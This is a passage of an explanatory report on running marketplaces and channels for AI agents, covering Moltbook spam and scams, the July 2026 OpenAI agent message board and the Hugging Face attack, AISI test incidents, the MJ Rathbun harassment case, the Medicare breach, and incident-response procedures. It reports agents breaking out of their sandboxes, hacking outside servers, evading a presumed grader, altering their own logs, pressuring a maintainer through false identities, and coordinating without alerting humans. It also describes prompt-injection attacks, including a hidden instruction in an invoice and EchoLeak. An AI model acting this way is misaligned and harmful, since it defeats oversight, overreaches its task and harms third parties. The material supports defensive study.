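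A limit of one post a minute would have stretched Hackerclaw's flood of 4,999 posts over three and a half days. Like the limit on new contacts, it would have to cover all of an operator's accounts combined. The average owner had 88 accounts, which could publish that many posts in under an hour if each had its own limit. A combined limit would also slow an honest operator whose many agents all have something to report.

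De Marzo and colleagues identified flooded posts partly by checking whether fewer than half of the comments were unique and whether there were fewer than one-fifth as many accounts as comments. A channel could run similar checks as comments arrive. The second check alone would also flag two bookkeeping agents exchanging 100 messages about one client, so it should trigger a delay or a review instead of a ban.

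To counter manufactured votes, the channel can count one vote per operator and ignore karma when deciding whom to trust with money. Large members may dislike this because small operators would have the same influence as firms with hundreds of agents.

### Scams

Two accounts published most or all of the largest group of scam posts on Moltbook, about 200 posts with fake trading signals. Another group of about 112 posts linked to cryptocurrency scams and came from 112 different accounts. A limit on repeated posts would catch the first group but not the second, because each account in the second posted about once.

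Other posts offered agents something useful. One promised free access to an expensive AI model if agents sent their requests through a stranger's server, which could have read every request and altered the answers. Others advertised new skills that came with unknown software. 10a Labs found malicious posts throughout ordinary discussions of trading and automation, so an agent couldn't avoid them by staying out of suspicious submolts.

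The most effective rule would probably be to stop new operators from posting links, files or commands until some of their work has been accepted. The marketplace could also let agents install tools only from a catalogue that people have reviewed. Both rules would exclude some useful contributions. Review also takes time and money, and OpenClaw's catalogue, ClawHub, relies on automated malware scans without requiring anyone to examine the code.

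For purchases, the marketplace can hold the money until the buyer accepts the work. This protects buyers from sellers who never deliver, but it delays payment to honest sellers. Holding the money doesn't help an agent that has already given away a password.

### Price collusion

Bookkeeping agents that can message one another could agree to quote $60 for a job they would otherwise do for $50. If 20 bakeries each bought one job a month, together they would overpay by $200 a month. We can't tell from Moltbook how often agents would fix prices like this, because its members mainly trade posts and votes. The karma-for-karma campaign shows only that somebody tried to organise an exchange of favours, and its posts probably came from one operator's script.

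Equal prices don't prove that agents have made an agreement. Ten agents built on the same model, with the same costs and instructions, might all quote $60 without exchanging a message. A marketplace could check for one by collecting some quotes as sealed bids. If the sealed bids are consistently lower than the open quotes for similar jobs, the marketplace has reason to examine the agents' messages and instructions.

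Sealed bids make it harder for agents to check that their partners are keeping to an agreement. They also hide the going rate from honest sellers, so a new bookkeeper might quote too little to cover its costs. As a compromise, the marketplace could publish average prices a month later. Agents might still coordinate through hidden messages.

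## The unapproved message board of July 2026

A message board that OpenAI had never approved appeared inside the company in July 2026. Agents wrote the messages themselves, whereas people may have dictated or scripted many of the posts on Moltbook. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

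OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They had access to the agents' logs, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. This reasoning is the main evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

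### An impossible test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

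Some of the tasks were impossible because exploiting the flaw couldn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimated the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

All the agents could install software from one shared store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

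The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also read their logs and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to evade the check.

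### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the board started, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the second agent became a leading coordinator. While active, it sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total in that period. Recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

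The agents also developed rules for using the board. They gave themselves names, addressed replies to each other and eventually set up personal mailboxes. The first mailbox, created on 9 July, never received a message, but another agent reinvented the idea a few hours later, and it spread. Agents wrote "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared file or project.

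These rules worked unevenly. When one file's owner stopped responding and the file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown and replaced the file only after nobody had objected. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then took their silence as consent.

Any agent could post to the board under any name, which is the problem signed Agent Cards are meant to solve. On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys and together sent 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

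Some experiments were likely to ruin an agent's run but could give the others useful information. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer went silent immediately after its experiment, and the others warned against repeating it.

Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A fellow agent told it that seeing its flag had already spoiled its chances, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the first agent didn't want to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

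### The attack and the agents that held back

The agents became interested in Hugging Face as a possible source of records showing how the grading worked. By then, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had got round the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data, and another agent confirmed the result.

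The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The second figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, some of which may have taken part only briefly. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

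Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents stayed out, and some of them may have done so only because they were busy with other work or their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues describe one clear refusal, by an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, but they give no count of such refusals.

Other agents set themselves limits but continued. One had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to do either, but kept using stolen credentials. Another found access to an email account and asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. An agent with the same name as the one that had posted the stolen credentials vetoed the email. It considered the email social engineering (tricking people into granting access), and the agent that had asked complied.

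None of the agents in the logs tried to alert a person. A search of about 1,300 logs found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some posted about it on the message board instead.

### From attack to containment

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped. The attack's eleven main coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

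| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI to an earlier message board; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of the software store, and replaces it |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents create a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
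| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first noticed the attack through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets.

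Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attackers' commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including steps the agents took before they reached Hugging Face.

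On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's staff discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and it had seen the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

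That day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, disabled 311 sections of the software store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It shut down the research model and related models over the following days, but found one more version still running on 29 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Replacing the store removed the old board, but the models still tended to create new ones. Agents had improvised message boards during training since May, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the behaviour.

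The new board also outlasted the attack, and other agents rediscovered it after 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the store.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times, for six days in total. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 logs, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, they received a much fuller set. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages and found a likely author for all but one, so their counts of agents and messages are probably close to the true numbers.

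The extra time changed the investigators' findings, because they learned only on the third visit that some agents had altered parts of their own records. They found small test changes in about 7% of the logs, whereas OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

Six days was far too short to read the logs, which often ran to millions of tokens each, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They didn't catch it lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Its descriptions of motives are therefore less reliable than the message counts.

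OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how it trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, and the missing details about training might help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

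Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the logs dated from 7 July or later. The terms also excluded the earlier training, OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends largely on OpenAI.

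The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge a conflict because they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected their decisions about drafting and removals. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for sharing so much data.

### Peer influence and approved channels

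The jump from 20% to over 90% may have come from agents following a crowd, but they could also have responded independently to the news of a way into Hugging Face, since most of them ran on the same model and faced similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and often found several motives in the same agent. It classed 97 as wanting information about the grading or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

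The board's clearest effect was that once one agent had found a credential or a working method, hundreds could use it. Some agents also treated the others' conduct as a reason to go ahead. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent that tried to delay its experiment is another example. Agents could also restrain each other, as the vetoed email shows. Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a board, so the size of the effect is unknown.

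The case is weak evidence about channels that an operator has approved. This board had no moderators, verified identities or message limits, and its members were hacking agents with reduced safeguards and often impossible tasks. A marketplace for bookkeeping agents would differ in all these respects. Its operators can still learn from how quickly one discovery spread and from the fact that no agent reported the attack to a person.

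OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not inherently a problem, and it trains its models to work together through an official tool. In its preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products made models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Those tests did not measure how agents behave on a shared board. OpenAI also found that models in training sometimes improvised channels when the official tool was switched off, but it is unclear whether they would have used only the official tool if it had been available.

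## Tracing and stopping a misbehaving agent

Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI's staff learned the agents were theirs. A victim can often block an agent long before anyone knows who runs it or why it misbehaved, so the first steps of a response shouldn't depend on knowing either.

Much of the procedure is the same as for any computer break-in. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's general advice for organisations of all kinds. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts that advice to AI systems, including agents. Both contain expert recommendations rather than results from trials. The table compares the steps for an account run by a person with those for one run by an agent.

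| Step | Person's account | Agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Staff can often wait for a complaint | Software may have to raise the alarm within seconds |
| 2. Hold | Lock the account | Stop payments and new contacts, if necessary for all the operator's agents |
| 3. Copy the evidence | Messages and login records | Also the model version, instructions, memory and tool calls |
| 4. Diagnose | Ask the account holder | Compare the agent's log with records it couldn't alter |
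| 5. Trace | Find one person | Find the instance, its sub-agents, the operator, the principal and the model provider |
| 6. Contain | Reset the password or ban the person | Also stop copies, cancel permissions and isolate stored instructions |

The Coalition tells responders to copy the evidence before they contain an incident. But an agent that takes two actions a second can take another 1,200 during a ten-minute copy. Responders can prevent this by briefly pausing the agent first, provided the pause stops it from acting and deletes nothing. Steps that destroy evidence, such as resetting the agent's memory, should come after the copy.

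### Detection

An agent that acts twice a second takes 3,600 actions in half an hour, while a person who acts every ten seconds takes 180. A moderator who needs half an hour to respond may be in time to limit the damage from the person's account, but not from the agent's. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting software take some containment measures automatically, such as halting an infected program, and authorising outside companies to do the same in certain attacks. Staff should still be able to choose measures manually.

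Speed, very regular timing, signed requests and activity around the clock suggest that an account belongs to an agent, though none proves it. On a channel where every member is an agent, changes in an agent's behavior are more useful signs to look for. The operator can check for unfamiliar tools, unexpected documents or a sudden rise in the amount of text the model processes, while the marketplace can check for new payment recipients and bursts of similar messages.

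These alarms miss harm that takes only a few actions, so people outside the organisation need a way to report problems. Nelson and colleagues advise staff to take such reports seriously, including claims that one of the organisation's own systems is attacking someone else's.

### The UK AISI tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slow attack of this kind in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attempted hacking exercises. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

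In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

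The unapproved activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

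AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the tests could have caught the behaviour sooner. An alarm based on speed alone might have missed it, because a few messages are enough to pressure a maintainer.

AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. It isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and some of the task instructions wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution. The tests show that an agent can behave this way, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary commercial agent would.

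### Preserving the evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the time of each step, the identity that acted, the model's input and output text, the model version, the documents retrieved and the tools used. A shared *trace ID* links steps on different services. Investigators need a log of the exact output because they can't recreate it by running the agent again, as a model may respond differently to the same input.

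Investigators can't rely on the agent's own log alone, because the agent may have altered it. Some of the agents on the July message board altered parts of their records, as the AISI agent did with its public activity. Investigators can check the agent's log against those from web servers, databases and payment services, as long as the agent has no permission to change them.

The Coalition also suggests copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A firm that rents its model usually can't do this, but it can record the exact version and ask the provider to keep it available.

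Nelson and colleagues want responders to protect the integrity of the evidence, record where it came from and restrict who can read it. A marketplace could calculate a fingerprint of each file as soon as it copies it, and record who made the copy and when. Complete logs are expensive to store and contain customers' private information, so the operator should decide what to keep before an incident.

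Investigators may have more evidence than they can read. The Record reports that AISI's 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, which AISI reviewed using both automated scanning and expert reading. The Coalition warns that attackers can also target AI tools used for such work. A message that hijacked the agent might also hijack the model that reads its log, so the investigator's tool should run in isolation, unable to send messages or change files.

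### Diagnosis

An agent's account of why it made a payment is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The records can help staff distinguish four causes.

| Cause | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The operator or customer ordered the act | The agent's instructions or a customer's request call for it | The agent may have rewritten its own instructions |
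| The agent erred | The instructions and inputs are ordinary, but the agent departs from them | A malicious message may be missing from the log |
| Someone hijacked the agent | Outside text that it read just before the act calls for the act | The operator may have planted the text as an excuse |
| Someone stole its credentials | The marketplace recorded acts that are missing from the agent's log | Someone may have deleted part of the log |

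Running the agent again on the same task can support a diagnosis of error, but one clean run proves little. If the agent makes the mistake 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will all go well. A 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once requires 59 runs. The runs should take place in a test environment where the agent can't repeat the harm.

If someone hijacked the agent, the next step depends on where the malicious text was. In the Coalition's sample procedure, if a user typed the text, responders suspend the session. If the agent retrieved it from a document, they filter or remove the document. If it is in the agent's own configuration, they take the agent offline.

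### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

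He considers two explanations. Someone may have told the agent to write the post, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour may have developed from the agent's personality file, called a "soul" file, which it can edit as it runs.

Shambaugh found that the agent had been active on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period. He takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. But as on Moltbook, regular timing can't rule out that a person gave the agent instructions in advance.

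The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment, but couldn't say which model had added or changed some of the lines in the soul file. Dated copies of the file, with a record of who or what made each change, might have shown where the hostility came from.

Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent drifted into it, because either way a person can suffer an attack that nobody can trace. That is true for the victim, but the cause affects what a responder should do next. If the operator ordered the attack, restoring an earlier soul file is useless because the operator can put the order back, so the platform should suspend the operator. If the agent drifted into it, the operator can restore the earlier file and prevent the agent from editing it. According to a Longterm Wiki copy of one of Shambaugh's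 later posts, the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. The operator is responsible for that delay in either case.

### Tracing

No one company can usually see every link between an account and the people and software behind it.

| Link | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|
| Account to operator | The marketplace, if it has verified the operator |
| Account to instance | The operator, and the marketplace if each instance has its own agent ID |
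| Instance to sub-agents | The operator, though a sub-agent at another company may be hard to follow |
| Instance to principal | The operator |
| Instance to model provider | The operator; the provider sees the operator's requests, but may not know which marketplace account they concern |
| The operator's accounts on different services | The operator, and often nobody else |

A marketplace should usually contact the operator first, because the operator can see the most. It can send the operator the account name, the times of the suspicious actions and the task numbers. The operator can use these to find the instance, then follow the trace ID to any sub-agents. The marketplace should use the contact details it verified when the operator joined. If it messages the account instead, the agent itself may answer, and the AISI case shows that an agent can invent people to support its story.

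AISI could quickly trace its alert to a particular run because it operated the agents and had their logs. Shambaugh could see only a GitHub account and a blog. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, MJ Rathbun's operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

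If an operator can't be found or won't answer, the marketplace can ask for help from the companies that host the agent, supply its model or process its payments. They may know who pays for the account, but privacy rules may prevent them from disclosing the name without a legal order. They can still act against the account.

### Containment

The measures below are listed roughly in order of how many innocent users they affect, from fewest to most. A responder should skip ahead if harm is spreading too fast for the milder measures to stop it.

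| Measure | Harm to innocent users |
|---|---|
| 1. Throttle the agent, or hold its payments and new contacts | Honest jobs finish late |
| 2. Suspend the instance | Its customers' jobs stop halfway |
| 3. Revoke its credentials and permissions | Other agents that share the credentials stop too |
| 4. Stop its sub-agents and, if necessary, its copies | Customers of blameless copies lose service |
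| 5. Quarantine its memory | Its customers temporarily lose saved preferences and work history |
| 6. Close the agent entrance | Other operators' agents lose access, while people can still use the website |
| 7. Ask the model provider to act | Blocking the operator may stop all its products; blocking the model affects everyone who uses it |

If a shop closes its agent entrance, it should also tighten the rate limit on its website, or the agents may move there. Chan and colleagues note that one machine can process requests for several instances together, so a model provider may be unable to stop just one instance by switching off a machine. Blocking the operator's account with the provider is more practical, but an operator that uses several providers can switch to another.

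Nelson and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for these measures in advance, including how long each should last. An emergency hold might expire after an hour unless a person renews it, so that an innocent operator doesn't stay blocked because someone forgot to lift the hold. Someone on duty also needs the authority to act. In the Coalition's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers advise.

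Investigators sometimes want to leave an attacker active so they can learn more. Nelson and colleagues describe moving the attacker to an isolated system to do this, but they warn that the delay can be dangerous and say the legal department should discuss the plan first. An agent that takes two actions a second will take 600 more if investigators watch it for five minutes. Watching it is justifiable only if none of those actions can reach a real customer.

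### Why a ban is not enough

Banning one account or changing a stolen password does not necessarily stop an agent, because its copies, stored instructions and permissions elsewhere may survive.

Suppose the bakery has given the accounting agent access to its email and bank records. The email company and the bank may each have issued the agent a token that works without the bakery's password. If the marketplace bans the agent, those tokens still work, and changing the password may not cancel them. The bakery has to withdraw the agent's permissions at each service, including any the agent passed to a sub-agent. It can do this much faster if the operator keeps a list of every permission its agents hold.

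Stored instructions can also restart an attack, as with the OpenClaw worm that saved itself in a settings file. For poisoned memory, the Coalition recommends isolating the affected entries, copying them, then removing the malicious ones. If the attack has changed how the agent plans its work, responders may need to reset the agent fully. A backup helps only if it was made before the attack.

In the AISI tests, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Ending the runs didn't remove this material, so AISI worked with GitHub to delete what remained there. Nelson and colleagues advise checking other likely targets as well as the known ones, because an attack may otherwise continue unnoticed elsewhere.

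### A timeline for an agent with 40 copies

Suppose the accounting firm runs its original agent and 40 copies on the marketplace, where the agents pay suppliers from customers' balances. One night, a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to send repeated $10 payments to an attacker's account. The times are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The original agent obeys the instruction and makes two payments a second |
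| 02:00:30 | After 60 payments, software stops the agent's payments, blocks the recipient across the marketplace and alerts a moderator |
| 02:05 | Two copies try to pay the same recipient, but the block stops them |
| 02:08 | The moderator holds payments by all 41 agents and calls the firm's verified emergency number |
| 02:20 | The firm freezes the 41 instances and copies their instructions, memory and logs |
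| 02:40 | The original agent's log contains all 60 payments, which makes stolen credentials unlikely. Its instructions haven't changed for a month, and all three agents read the same invoice just before trying to pay. The firm concludes that someone hijacked them |
| 02:50 | The firm finds and stops a sub-agent that the original agent had started at another company. It revokes the three agents' credentials and their permissions at customers' banks |
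| 03:10 | The marketplace finds that the supplier sent a file of the same size to 25 other operators' agents. It holds those agents' payments and alerts their operators |
| 03:30 | The firm quarantines the three agents' memories |
| 04:00 | The other 38 agents, which never received the invoice, resume work with new credentials and low payment limits |

The attacker got $600. If nobody had acted until 02:30, the original agent would have made 3,600 payments and the two copies 3,000 each, totaling $96,000. The wider hold made customers of 38 blameless agents wait almost two hours, but the moderator had good reason to suspect the other copies after two had tried to make the same payment. With a human bookkeeper, the marketplace could have locked one account and let the firm's other employees keep working.

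A more patient attacker could avoid the alarm. If each of the 41 agents made one $10 payment a minute, always to a different account, together they would send $24,600 in an hour without any of them seeming unusually fast. The marketplace therefore also needs a limit on the total that one operator's agents can pay to new recipients.

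## Undoing harm, reporting it and readmitting the agent

At 04:00, three of the accounting firm's agents are still in quarantine and 38 are back at work. The attacker still has $600, the customers don't know their money is missing, and nobody has decided when the three agents may return.

### What a rollback can reverse

Rollback is easiest when someone has prepared for it. Chan and colleagues cite software by Patil and others (2024) that can return a language model's working environment to an earlier saved state. The accounting firm could save a customer's books before each job and restore them if the agent garbled them. Reversing anything outside the firm's systems requires another company's cooperation.

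| Action | What can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A bank, card company or marketplace returns the money | Money the recipient has already withdrawn |
| Order | The seller cancels it | Shipping costs and lost sales |
| Post or message | The channel deletes it | Copies, and instructions that other agents have saved |
| Permission | The service withdraws it | Whatever the agent did with it |
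| Changed file | The owner restores a backup | Gaps where people worked after the backup |
| Disclosed data | Nothing | The owner can replace a password but not a medical history |
| Physical harm | Nothing | The injury, for which the victim can only get compensation |

Delays make payments easier to reverse. If the marketplace had held every payment to a new recipient for an hour, it could have returned the whole $600, but honest new suppliers would also have waited an hour for their money.

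Two parties can agree on a rollback before they deal with each other. Chan and colleagues suggest a contract that cancels a transaction if an independent third party finds that one agent hijacked the other. Such a contract might make customers more willing to deal with strangers' agents, but the third party would need both sides' logs.

Sellers have reasons to resist cancellations, since they can't predict demand if the share of cancelled orders keeps changing, and someone has to review each request. Chan and colleagues think governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh these burdens, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card charges.

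### Who pays for the loss

If nobody can recover the $600 from the attacker, the customers, the firm or the marketplace has to bear the loss. Chan and colleagues point out that knowing who runs an agent doesn't settle who is liable. A marketplace could make the operator pay by default, except when a customer gave reckless instructions or when losses grew because the marketplace's moderators ignored an alarm.

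Refunding every loss, like letting customers cancel unwanted desks too easily, would create *moral hazard*, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost. Under the insurance that Chan and colleagues suggest, users would pay a premium, a deductible (the first part of each loss) or a share of the cost.

The deductible may have to be large. Suppose the accounting firm has a 10% chance each year of losing $6,000 to a hijacking, and a filter that costs $300 a year would cut the chance to 2%. The filter prevents an average of $480 in losses a year, so it is worth buying. But if the marketplace refunds everything, the filter saves the firm nothing. With a $1,000 deductible, it saves the firm $80 a year, which is still less than it costs. The filter would pay for itself only if the deductible were above $3,750, and a loss that size could ruin a small operator.

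An insurer could keep the $1,000 deductible and charge less to firms that use the filter. Its expected claims would fall from $500 to $100 a year, so it could cut the premium by up to $400. Together with the $80, that would more than cover the cost of the filter. The insurer would have to check that firms kept the filter on.

### Telling the people affected

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

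The break-in took place on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, but told nobody in the Australian government until 10 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after that. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, but the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

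Each delay had a different cause. OpenAI went up to 55 days without knowing what its agent had done, a delay that better monitoring might have prevented. Australia's systems also missed the breach. The government's investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 more days while the victim remained unaware. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An earlier warning would have let the agency fix the flaw before someone else found it.

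The last delay began when OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. If OpenAI had a security officer's telephone number, calling would probably have been faster.

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July shows that some victims are harder to identify. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reports that three of the company's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious package from one of them, Mythos 5, appeared on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and ran on 15 systems. Deleting such a package prevents new downloads but does not remove the copies already on people's computers, and the owners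 of those computers may have no dealings with Anthropic.

A notice should therefore come in two parts. The first can go out within a day and needs only the affected system, the times, the agent's known actions, what the recipient should do now and a person to call. The explanation can follow. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a public one might point attackers to an unfixed flaw, so the first part should be private. The parties should also agree when to publish. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready.

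The accounting firm would tell the bookkeeping marketplace and the customers whose money it lost. The marketplace would warn the 25 other operators whose agents received the invoice. If tests suggested the underlying model was at fault, the firm would also tell the model's provider.

### What an incident report should contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with the possible causes of an incident and identifies the information that would reveal them. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the particular job, such as an unclear request or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are observable failures in which the agent misses an input, misunderstands it, makes a bad choice or carries out a good one badly. Using the term doesn't imply that an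 agent thinks like a person.

The accounting firm's incident had a cause of each kind. The firm's software didn't filter incoming invoices, the invoice contained a hidden instruction, and the agent treated that instruction as if it came from the customer. If the report listed only the invoice as the cause, the firm would remain vulnerable to similar invoices.

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in every report from the more sensitive material that developers and operators should keep for investigators.

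| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts without private details | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and surrounding software, with times and anonymised user and session IDs |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings that aren't sensitive | Design and training documents, and a list of changes in each version |
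| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions, access requirements and use of personal data | What the agent did with the tool, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, illustrates why the private material is needed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. But readers of the public advisories can't tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might help answer this, though it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

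Because complete logs are costly and sensitive, Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them briefly by default, and longer for agents that can make purchases or financial decisions. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation. If OpenAI had kept its own training logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the records of the Medicare break-in weeks before the August review.

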